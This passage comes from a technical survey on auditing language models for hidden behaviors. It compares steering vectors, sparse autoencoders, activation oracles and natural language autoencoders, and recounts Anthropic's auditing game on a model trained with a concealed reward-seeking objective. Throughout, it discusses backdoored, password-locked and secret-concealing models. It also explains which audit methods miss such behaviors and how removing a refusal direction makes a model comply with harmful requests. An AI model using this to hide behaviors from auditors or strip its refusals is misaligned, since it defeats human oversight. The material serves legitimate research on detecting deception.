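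All these weight methods require the original model, which the auditor may not have. A developer could also easily evade WeightWatch by rearranging the model's internal dimensions so that its matrices no longer line up with the original's. The weight difference would then be suspiciously large but would no longer identify the behavior.

### Coverage by type of behavior

| Hidden behavior | Unsupervised steering | Sparse autoencoder |
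|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with striking output, no triggered text available | **Measured:** found two planted backdoors in small models | **Inferred:** unlikely to have a dedicated feature |
| Backdoor, triggered text available | **Inferred:** adds little to find the output, which the text already produces | **Measured:** features detect or control some planted backdoors |
| Slight error or bias | **Measured:** missed the multiplication backdoor | **Inferred:** likely to miss weak or rare features |
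| Password-locked capability | **Measured:** recovered 32 percent of the gap in mathematics, using known answers to choose the vector | **Measured:** unlocked a model that openly refused<br>**Inferred:** uncertain for feigned incompetence |
| Behavior limited to certain users or later turns | **Inferred:** likely to miss it unless the prompts let it appear | **Inferred:** may find it if the text includes those conversations |
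| Behavior that needs several conditions | **Inferred:** curvature may help; a linear search may miss it | **Inferred:** may show a combination of features when all the conditions are present |
| Hidden objective | **Inferred:** may reveal separate behaviors but not what connects them | **Measured:** separated concealing from confessing replies, given examples of both |

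## Putting a name to what was found

An auditor names a sparse-autoencoder feature from the passages that activate it, and a steering vector from the replies the model gives when steered with it. These two kinds of evidence can lead to different names for the same direction.

### Two labels for one direction

Suppose a feature in Tally's dictionary and a vector from a MELBO search point in the same direction, but the auditor doesn't know this.

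To label the feature, the auditor collects the passages that activate it most and asks a language model to describe what they share. The top passages are a supplier's letter about overdue invoices, a bank's refusal of an overdraft, and a message from an owner who can't meet payroll. The language model suggests "businesses in financial trouble". *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to score such a label. A language model uses the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the share of its predictions that are correct. No person has to read anything, so developers can label and score a whole dictionary.

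To label the vector, the auditor has Tally answer several prompts with and without it:

| Prompt | Reply without the vector | Reply with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a bakery's sales for next quarter | Sales grow by 4 percent | Sales fall by 9 percent |
| Should I hire a second driver? | Yes, if deliveries keep rising | Wait, because demand may not last |
| Write a birthday message for an employee | A cheerful message | A cheerful message that mentions a hard year ahead |

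From the first row alone, the vector might seem to be about bakeries. All three rows together suggest "expects business to get worse".

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure. One language model compares steered and unsteered answers to 10 general instructions and proposes a description. Another then rates, from 0 to 2, how well steered answers to 128 other instructions fit that description. A typical DCT has 512 directions, so proposing descriptions for all of them would take 5,120 steered answers, and scoring those descriptions would take another 65,536. An auditor would therefore probably score only the most promising descriptions.

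Both labels are accurate, but each omits something important. An auditor who saw "businesses in financial trouble" in a list of features would probably skip it, since any bookkeeping assistant needs that concept. "Expects business to get worse" is much more suspicious, but it doesn't show which customers get the pessimistic forecasts.

### When a label doesn't match the effect

A feature's label can mislead an auditor who reads it as a description of what the feature causes. Researchers usually guard against this by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one such test is not enough. They vary the strength and compare a single feature with several features added together and with random directions that distort the residual stream by a similar amount.

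The researchers studied small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Each model answered introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. The researchers then ranked SAE features by how well they distinguished introspective answers written in the model's characteristic vocabulary from its other answers. They labeled some of the top features based on the text that activated them most, then steered the model with those features.

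One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Amplifying it reduced disclaimers, the opposite of what we would expect if the label described the feature's effect. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 87.5 percent without steering to 34.4 percent at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000. At 500 the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but most of these replies kept repeating phrases, and only 12 of 96 passed the researchers' test for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

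A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. Steering at a strength of −200 cut the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 percent and raised the share written as a collective "we" from 5.6 to 100 percent. Nearly 90 percent of these replies were intact. The feature therefore controlled two ways of speaking, but its label described only one.

Some effects appeared only when the researchers changed several features at once. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a strength of 500 left recipes and tire-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three sometimes produced meaningless codes laid out like a recipe. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions caused about the same distortion. Nobody could have predicted this effect from the label of any single feature. The evidence that the combination matters is weaker for Llama,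 where suppressing one feature hard enough to match the distortion did about as much damage as suppressing three.

The study can't show how often labels fail in this way. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other clear case, but Qwen's text was already breaking down when steering was strong enough to change its style. The labels also came from the study's own sample of replies, and passages from a larger collection of text might have revealed the second voice.

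A description of what a MELBO vector does may hold only at the vector length $R$ used to generate the replies the auditor read. An automated labeler could also describe broken text as if it were a behavior. The usual checks for broken output flag very short replies and words repeated many times in a row, but they passed replies whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

Wang and colleagues tested the link between labels and effects on a much larger scale. They trained 90 SAEs on three Gemma and Qwen models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well labels predicted when its features were active. They scored steering with the *AXBENCH* procedure on 100 labeled features per SAE, choosing the steering strength on five instructions and testing it on five others.

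The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores, measured by Kendall's $\tau_b$, was about 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, $\tau_b$ is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair and 0 if it does so in half of them. A value of 0.298 means it steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent among those with more than 500 active features per token.

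The correlation between SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance disappeared when Wang and colleagues compared the SAEs using only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. Selecting features this way improved steering scores by about 53 percent over the best earlier selection rule, so it did find features with strong effects.

The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show whether the well-labeled features within one dictionary are also the ones that control behavior, which is what an auditor needs to know. Xie's lowercase features suggest that they may not be, since their labels mentioned audio and punctuation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Arad and colleagues, who found that features that represent their input well rarely have a strong effect on the output. They also cite a possible remedy from Gur-Arieh and colleagues,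 which is to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output, the same way an auditor would name a steering vector.

### Borrowing labels from a dictionary

An auditor with hundreds of unnamed steering vectors might use an SAE to avoid reading all those replies. A steering vector lies in the same space as the model's activations, so an SAE should in principle be able to break it into features that already have labels. The simplest way is to pass the vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation, but Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that the resulting list of features can be badly misleading.

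They used contrastive activation addition to build a steering vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They then passed this vector and a vector of zeros through a public SAE. Although the zero vector carries no information, four of its five most active features were also in the steering vector's top five. The strongest shared feature had an activation of 89 for the zero vector and 95 for the steering vector.

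This happened because a steering vector lies outside the range of inputs the SAE was designed for. Ordinary activations share a large component, whatever the text. In Gemma, this component points strongly away from the feature that topped both lists, and the encoder adds about 86 to that feature's value to compensate. The steering vector lacks this component because it was made by subtracting one set of activations from another, but the encoder still adds the 86. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the component. A MELBO vector starts out random and isn't built from activations, so it would probably have the same problem.

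SAEs also can't represent a push *away* from a feature, because they allow only positive values. Suppose Tally's dictionary has a "business growth" feature with direction $g=(1,0)$ and a "burglary" feature with direction $b=(-0.8,0.6)$. The steering vector is

$$v=-5g=(-5,0),$$

so it simply makes Tally less inclined to expect growth. Assume that the encoder reads each feature with a dot product, adds nothing, and sets negative results to zero:

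$$g\cdot v=-5\;\rightarrow\;0,\qquad b\cdot v=(-0.8)(-5)+(0.6)(0)=4\;\rightarrow\;4.$$

The SAE's growth feature is therefore inactive, and its burglary feature is strongly active. The reconstruction is $4b=(-3.2,2.4)$, which accounts for 64 percent of the vector's squared length, so the auditor might not notice a problem even after checking the reconstruction error. The auditor would conclude that the vector activates the concept of burglary in Tally.

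Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this. Their corrigibility vector pointed away from one feature, and the SAE gave that feature an activation of zero. A second feature, whose direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the first, then appeared to be active, although it was rarely active on the prompts used to build the vector. Steering vectors probably often point away from features, since 51.2 percent of the features active on those prompts were more active on the examples *without* the target behavior. Testing both signs of a steering vector doesn't avoid the problem, because $-v$ pushes away from every feature that $v$ pushes toward.

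Gradient pursuit uses the SAE's dictionary without its encoder. It adds features one at a time, choosing whichever best matches the part of the vector still unexplained and then readjusting all the strengths. This removes the problem with the added constants but not necessarily the problem of negative values, since a version that allows only positive strengths would still choose "burglary" in the example above.

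The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that gradient pursuit worked well on a refusal direction in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Removing this direction from the model's activations makes it comply with harmful requests. Two features were enough to rebuild the direction, and removing the rebuilt version worked better than removing the original, with no loss on a general knowledge test. Both features seemed related to refusal, and one was especially active on apologies. The researchers found the same two features by encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and comparing the averages. They warn that the result may not be robust, because it comes from 100 test requests and changes with the number of features allowed. A vector that made the model sycophantic seemed less effective when rebuilt from three features.

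The same post includes a direct test on vectors from unsupervised steering. The researchers ran a MELBO search on Phi-3 Mini with a single multiplication problem, adding vectors at layer 10 and measuring the change at layer 20. One vector made replies begin with an asterisk. They decomposed its effect at layer 20 rather than the vector itself because they expected the layers in between to have turned it into something cleaner.

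The researchers found two features, both active on arithmetic word problems. Steering with one turned unrelated instructions into arithmetic problems, and steering with the other made the model write "NO" and then break down. Neither feature explained the asterisk, so the decomposition seems to have captured the subject of the prompt instead of the vector's effect. In a smaller Gemma model, a reconstruction from 16 features kept the verbose style of one MELBO vector, but that experiment had a formatting bug. No other MELBO vector had an accurate reconstruction. The researchers called the results weak and did not expect to continue the work.

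As a fix, Hiramatsu and colleagues have since proposed training a small SAE on differences between activations, so that steering vectors are the kind of input it was trained on. They pair activations from two sets of text, such as medical and general answers, subtract one from the other, and train a dictionary of 16 features on the differences. The decoder has no constant term, so every reconstruction is a sum of feature directions. Feature values still have to be positive, but a direction such as "less growth" can now be its own feature. The researchers name each feature from steered replies, as described earlier, rather than from the passages that activate it.

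Some steering vectors turned out to contain parts that work against each other. The researchers built a vector from unsafe and safe answers, which should have made models comply with harmful requests but mostly didn't. The small dictionaries contained features for calling a request illegal or withholding the details. Removing one of these features from the vector at layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's score on a test of harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352. The same kind of edit made almost no difference at a later layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

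The experiments used only vectors built from two contrasting sets of text, and Tally's auditor has no examples of the hidden behavior to build such a vector from. An auditor could perhaps train a small dictionary on the changes that many MELBO or DCT vectors cause at the target layer, but this is untested. The naming procedure is easier to reuse because it needs only a vector and some ordinary instructions.

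### Models that describe activations in words

Another approach is to train a language model to read activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The roughly one million training examples included questions about the other model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one H100 processor.

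To ask about a vector $v$, the auditor writes a question with a placeholder token, and the oracle adds the vector to its own activation $h$ at that token:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The formula rescales every vector to the length of $h$, so an oracle can accept an ordinary activation, a difference between two activations or an SAE feature. Tally's auditor could insert a steering vector and ask, "What would this make the assistant do?" But rescaling discards the vector's original length, which can change what the vector does.

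The oracles could find information that the audited model was trained not to reveal. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The test closest to steering used the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model. For example, the oracle could tell from this difference on an innocuous prompt that one model had been trained on risky financial advice. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles with earlier methods on four auditing tasks, none of which used vectors from an unsupervised search.

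Such tests are also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. If so, its success is weak evidence that it could describe a MELBO vector, which has no surrounding text to reconstruct.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. They train the pair to minimize

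$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Both start as copies of the audited model and first practice on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The finished pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions have already helped in a real audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

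However, NLA descriptions often contain false details. For example, a description might name the right dynasty but the wrong king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens. An auditor can't do this with a single steering vector, but sampling several descriptions of it might serve a similar purpose.

The training objective rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system built by Chalnev. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the reconstructor could decode the other model's output, not that the descriptions were good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that training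 on summaries helps prevent descriptions that only the reconstructor can interpret. But even readable descriptions can work as a code. In artificial tests with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the describing model and the reconstructor consistently came to rely on false statements.

An NLA can also run in reverse, turning text into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Steering with this vector changed the rhyme about half the time. An auditor with an unnamed MELBO vector needs to do the opposite and describe a vector in words.

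Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to that task. They gave NLAs combinations of activations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and checked the descriptions for "queen". Across four models, the descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the description of the third word alone ("woman" in this example) never mentioned the expected word, the combination produced it 77 to 82 percent of the time, so the result didn't simply come from an association between the two. NLAs can therefore handle the subtraction that misleads an SAE.

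The researchers then subtracted the activations of original models from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions of these differences revealed the word for most versions, and further training on such differences improved the results. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the concealing model didn't have to write anything. On models trained to give bad advice, Blasi Núñez and colleagues report that NLAs did better than a method that uses only a model's replies but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

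The tests did not include MELBO or DCT vectors, but a similar experiment would be easy to set up. An NLA reads only one layer, and an auditor could make that the target layer of the search. The change a steering vector causes at that layer is a difference between two activations of the same model, much like the differences in these experiments. The auditor could then compare the NLA's description of the change with the steered replies.

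The Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic, needs no second language model. It uses the average Jacobian $\bar J$ from one layer to the model's output scores, taken over many prompts and tokens. Multiplying a steering vector by it,

$$\bar J v,$$

gives an estimate of how much the vector raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. The auditor reads the tokens at both ends of the list. For Tally's gloomy vector, words like "decline" and "shortfall" might be near the top.

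An independent researcher tried the lens on directions from an unsupervised search of Gemma-4-31B, a base model. The search looked for directions with a large average effect on the model's output probabilities. For the strongest direction at layer 30, the lens listed British spellings at one end and corporate vocabulary at the other. This was a useful hint, but steering showed that the direction affected much more than vocabulary, so a label based on the lens alone would have missed most of the effect. Steered one way, the model wrote a history of an English village that described a manor and its lords. Steered the other way, it described new homes and businesses. When asked to invent a person, it produced a kindly Hungarian teacher or an American doctor, depending on which way it was steered.

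This analysis was informal and unfinished, and it involved neither a hidden behavior nor vectors from MELBO or a DCT. Averaging could also obscure effects in an audit. If a direction changes Tally's forecasts only when an account number is present, and few of the prompts contain one, the effect will barely show in the average.

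## Checking that a finding belongs to the model

An accurate name for a steering vector describes how Tally behaves while the auditor is altering its activations. Customers use Tally without steering, and a vector can push activations into states that no conversation would produce. If the auditor finds a behavior in such a state, the finding doesn't show that Tally behaves that way without steering.

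### States that no prompt produces

Suppose one of Tally's neurons outputs zero unless its input exceeds 3.5, and no conversation ever raises that input above 3. A steering vector that raises the input to 5 makes the neuron output 1.5, and the forecast turns gloomy. Tally's own weights produced the gloomy forecast, but no customer will ever see it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often create activations unlike the model's natural ones. Rebuilding activations with an SAE does this too, so the objection isn't limited to steering vectors. They call the difference harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. How much the difference matters depends on the claim. The neuron above is enough to show that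 Tally can write gloomy forecasts, but not that it writes them for customers.

People usually reply that adding random vectors of the same length mostly changes only the wording of the model's answer, so a vector that produces a striking new behavior must align with something the later layers respond to. MELBO has also recovered planted backdoors, so a search can reach real hidden behaviors. But later layers may respond strongly to an input they never receive in practice, as the neuron does.

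*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) found that steering in a random direction could raise the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent. Steering with SAE features that had innocuous meanings had a comparable effect. An auditor therefore has to measure how often random vectors produce the suspicious behavior.

A search may favor unnatural pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then trained a direction so that swapping its value between prompts would switch a model's output between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways worked by driving neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the direction's successes depended mainly on those pathways, which were easier for the optimizer to use than the model's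 own. Liu and Chen did not test MELBO, but its objective also rewards a large effect, however the model produces it.

Measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones doesn't solve the problem. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. Those successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger the planted pathway.

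In a better test, Liu and Chen reran each altered computation while keeping every neuron in later layers within the range it had shown in natural runs with the same answer. If the computation then no longer supported the answer, the answer had depended on unusual activity. The test worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

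In models without planted pathways, the same test gave mostly reassuring results. At most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. But when Liu and Chen barred a search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons. The test also can't rule out hidden pathways that keep every neuron in range, since it had detected no more than 2.6 percent of the successes that used planted pathways of that kind.

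This test can also mistake a real backdoor for an artifact. A backdoor can depend on neurons that are inactive in every conversation the auditor has collected, because none of those conversations contains the trigger. Only an unaltered prompt that produces the behavior can settle whether it is real.

### Checks on a steering vector

Five checks help separate a real finding from an artifact, though a real finding can fail some of them.

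| Check | Result that counts against the vector | Why a real finding might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | They produce gloomy forecasts about as often | The behavior may be easy to trigger |
| New prompts | Gloom appears only on the prompt used in the search | The behavior may need a particular context |
| Same vector in a reference model | That model becomes just as gloomy | The hidden behavior may reuse an existing direction |
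| Several lengths | Gloom appears only when the text is already breaking down | The behavior may have a sharp threshold |
| Ordinary prompts, no vector | None of them produces gloom | The trigger may be missing |

The search selects vectors with unusually large effects on later layers, so the candidate can disrupt Tally more than random vectors of the same length do. The auditor should also compare it with other vectors from the same search and with random vectors scaled up until they change the target layer by a similar amount. If those also make Tally pessimistic, pessimism may just be how Tally responds to any large disturbance.

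The best reference model is the one Tally's developer fine-tuned to make Tally. An unrelated model would have different internal coordinates, so the same vector would mean something else. If the original model needs a vector three times as long as Tally does to become gloomy, fine-tuning has probably made that behavior easier to reach. If both models are equally sensitive, that is weaker evidence that fine-tuning played no part, because fine-tuning can act through a direction that already existed, such as GPT-4o's "toxic persona".

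The last check can't require a prompt that reproduces the steered activations exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that such a prompt almost certainly doesn't exist. Prompts can be listed one by one, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and moving one of these points by a fixed vector will almost certainly put it somewhere no prompt reaches. This is also true of vectors that reveal real behavior, so the proof doesn't help distinguish them from artifacts. It also doesn't show how close a prompt could come to the steered activations.

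Mishra and colleagues also tested this on three small models. They could recover the original prompt token by token from unsteered activations, but the search failed at the first token when they used steered activations. In one model, putting 32 to 64 example exchanges before a request eventually produced behavior similar to steering, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as the researchers added examples. A prompt can therefore produce similar behavior through different internal states, so the auditor should look for the behavior itself.

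For Tally, the auditor could run the unaltered model on stored customer conversations, starting with those whose activations point most strongly along the vector. If some of the forecasts are gloomy, the auditor could then take 40 sets of accounts and request two forecasts for each, using prompts that are identical except that one includes the customer's account number. If the forecast is lower with the number in 37 of the 40 pairs, that would show, without altering any activations, that Tally has the behavior and that the account number triggers it. If no prompt produces a gloomy forecast, the candidate is unconfirmed but not ruled out, because the auditor may not have tried the trigger.

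### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

An average over new prompts can hide cases where a vector has the opposite effect. If a vector lowers Tally's forecasts by 20 percent on 60 prompts and raises them by 5 percent on the other 40, the average change is a 10 percent drop. The description "makes forecasts gloomier" would be wrong for 40 percent of the prompts. The auditor should look at how the effects vary across prompts and check what the exceptions have in common.

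Such variation is common even when researchers build a vector for a known behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reviews work in which vectors that worked on average had no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. The thesis also examines warning signs of this unreliability, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2 7B Chat.

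Steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated activations with the behavior from those without it. This is probably because a single direction approximates some behaviors poorly. If Tally's pessimism takes a different form for cash flow than for sales, no fixed vector will reproduce both well.

A MELBO vector doesn't come from pairs, so the auditor can't apply these tests directly. The auditor could instead measure how the vector changes the target layer on 20 different prompts and check whether the changes point in similar directions, but this is untested as a predictor for unsupervised vectors. If the auditor later finds ordinary prompts with and without the behavior, they can also run the separation test.

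### How many false candidates to expect

A search that produces hundreds of vectors will produce some suspicious ones by chance. Suppose a first test wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless vectors, and a DCT search of Tally returns 512. Even if all of them are harmless, the auditor should expect

$$512\times0.02\approx10$$

false candidates. Finding ten vectors that seem to make Tally dishonest would therefore be no evidence that Tally hides anything.

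A second test with the same error rate, if it is independent of the first, would leave

$$512\times0.02\times0.02\approx0.2$$

false candidates on average. There would still be about a 19 percent chance of at least one if the errors are also independent across vectors. Now suppose that one of the 512 vectors is real and passes both tests. After the first test, it is one of about 11 candidates. After the second, it is usually the only one left.

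Most of the benefit of a second test depends on its being independent of the first. Asking the same language model to judge a second reply to the same prompt would repeat many of the same mistakes. If half of the false candidates pass again, about five remain instead of 0.2. New prompts and a different judge make the second test more independent, and comparing forecasts with the customers' actual accounts is better still. The auditor also has to settle on a description of the behavior beforehand. An auditor who looks for "gloomy forecasts" in the first test but accepts "odd remarks about debt" in the second gives each vector several chances to pass.

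A stricter second test will also discard real findings. If it detects real behaviors 80 percent of the time, it will miss one in five. For a potentially serious behavior, it may be worth running a third test on vectors that narrowly fail the second.

### Many vectors for one behavior

The number of suspicious vectors is a poor guide to the number of hidden behaviors. The clearest demonstration is the post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, from the 2024 MATS program. Its author started with a MELBO vector that made the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python, then trained new vectors to cause the same change at layer 16, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.

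The model's stream has 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. The search produced 1,558 before the rest shrank toward zero, and more than 800 of them made the model write code. For roughly the first 700, the next-token probabilities at the start of the reply were almost the same as with the original vector. The search was designed to find duplicates, so these numbers don't show how many an ordinary search would return. But the DCT search for ways around refusals wasn't designed to find duplicates, and at least 240 of its 512 directions had the same effect.

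Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer one explanation. For small pushes, the change in the output is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. If later layers ignore a direction $v_0$, then $Jv_0=0$ and

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv .$$

Suppose later layers respond only to the first entry of a two-entry stream. The vectors $(4,2)$ and $(4,-8)$ are at right angles, since $4\times4-2\times8=0$, yet both add 4 to the first entry. The second is twice as long, so shrinking it to the length of the first would halve its effect. Similarly, the coding vectors were longer than the original, which had length 7, and some stopped producing code when the author cut them to that length.

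But the linear explanation predicts that averaging the vectors preserves their effect. The average of the two vectors above is $(4,-3)$, which still pushes the first entry by 4. When the author averaged the first 20 coding vectors, the model wrote no code and gave its ordinary reply, so at least some of these vectors must work in ways the linear approximation doesn't capture. The model might store a common concept like coding in many directions, or the vectors might work by putting the model in unnatural states. To test this, the author suggested letting the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. Tally's auditor could run the same check on any gloomy forecasts made without steering.

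The auditor has to group vectors by what they do. One approach is to steer with each candidate on the same dozen varied prompts, compare the complete replies, and group the vectors whose effects match. The auditor can then test the shortest effective vector from each group. If ten candidates form groups of seven, two and one, there are three possible behaviors to investigate. The seven similar vectors do not count as seven confirmations, because they may all share the same flaw.

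Comparing vectors only on a broad trait risks merging ones that differ. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding perpendicular directions to a steering vector made little difference to how classifiers scored traits such as politeness. But adding a perpendicular direction as long as the steering vector moved the model's next-token scores between 54 and 105 percent as far as the steering vector alone had, so the classifiers missed much of the change. If the auditor of Tally groups vectors under "pessimistic", the group could include both a vector that lowers every forecast and one that lowers forecasts only for customers in debt.

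### Matching checks for features

An SAE feature has an advantage over a steering vector because the auditor first sees the feature active on real text. This answers the objection about unnatural states only if the auditor doesn't change the activations. Amplifying a feature can create an unnatural state, just as adding a vector can, so the auditor needs to run the same random controls.

Ablation, which means clamping the suspected feature to zero, is the more informative test, but it also needs a comparison, so the auditor should ablate other features that are equally active in the same gloomy conversations. If ablating any of them improves the forecasts just as much, the effect isn't specific to the suspected feature.

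If ablation has no effect, the feature may still matter, because Tally could represent the same information in another feature. Later layers can also compensate for what the auditor removed, which is known as self-repair. Liu and Chen warn that this makes clamping an imperfect measure of how much a component contributes. Removing a small group of related features may reveal an effect that removing them one at a time hides, as long as the auditor also removes random groups of the same size for comparison.

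If the feature is equally active when the original model reads the same conversations, it explains Tally's behavior only if Tally uses it differently. The auditor can test this by ablating the feature in both models.

False candidates are a bigger problem for features because there are so many of them. The researcher's cutoff of about $7.6\times10^{-7}$ for the copy of Anthropic's reward-seeking model could exclude a weak but real feature. The auditor can use a less strict cutoff by splitting the conversations in half. On the first half, a cutoff of 0.001 would flag about 66 harmless features. The auditor then tests only the flagged features on the second half. With 66 of them, the corrected cutoff is $0.05/66$, or about 0.00076, roughly a thousand times less strict than the original. The two halves must have different customers, since otherwise a feature for one unusual business could pass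 both tests.

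## Results from audits where the answer was known

Researchers can score an audit only if somebody knows what the auditor should have found. Since 2025, three large tests have given auditors model organisms without telling them what behavior had been planted. All three tested SAEs, though one did so only after its auditors had learned the answers. None of the three lists unsupervised steering among its methods.

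### Four teams, one hidden objective

In the earliest test, Anthropic asked four teams to audit its reward-seeking version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had learned about the 52 flaws in reward models from documents that looked like paper abstracts, company memos and webinar transcripts, and that often credited a fictional Oxford study with discovering the flaws. Its later training combined fine-tuning on example replies with reinforcement learning from a simulated reward model.

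Before the game, the researchers checked that the model had learned an objective and not just separate habits. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw, such as a preference for code blocks, and then asked about a different article. The model tended to put code blocks in its answer, and did so more often than when the report attributed the same kind of preference to, say, mathematicians. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku showed almost no such difference.

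The teams knew nothing about this training. They had about a day to look for anything worrying. The organizers would then ask them to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the reward-model flaws and list more than 90 percent of them.

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Hours worked | Researcher-hours |
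|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | A feature active on a sentence about worrying AI behavior | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd replies, then related features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Forced openings to replies, then keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation through an API only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

All three successful teams found the planted documents in the training data. That data included 4.5 million sequences of ordinary text, with about one planted document in every 10,000.

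Team 1 was a single researcher, who typed "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the sentence's final period. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the planted documents. The researcher would have found it much sooner by starting with the features active on the word "behaviors".

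The 90 minutes this took make auditing with SAEs look faster than it was. The organizers had planned only one team with SAEs. When one member found the documents before most of the others were awake, the organizers split the team so that the rest could continue. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest from a larger group, and the rest of that group needed 31 researcher-hours.

Team 2 first chatted with the model and noted its odd replies. It found a feature that was active when the model suddenly changed the subject, for example to recommend a movie, and then looked at features with similar directions. One of them led to fine-tuning examples, only 44 out of roughly 70,000, in which the developers had accidentally left tags for a private scratchpad. The team used the tags to write the opening of the model's replies, a technique called prefilling, and this exposed more of the model's habits.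 Finally, the team listed the habits in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt led to the documents.

Team 3 also used prefilling. It started the assistant's replies with notes about what to remember not to mention, drew hundreds of samples, and noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found a planted document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", one of the fictional names that the language model kept reusing when it wrote those documents. Real training data would probably not contain a clue like that, but Anthropic believes the planned search would have worked immediately.

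Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors and never found their cause. It could have done so in principle, because the model would describe the Oxford study and all 52 flaws if asked about the study by name.

Team 3 had the weights but only sampled text from the model, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data, although the teams also had different members. An outside auditor examining Tally would have the weights but not the training data. No team was in that position, so the game can't show how much SAEs would help such an auditor.

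### What the features added

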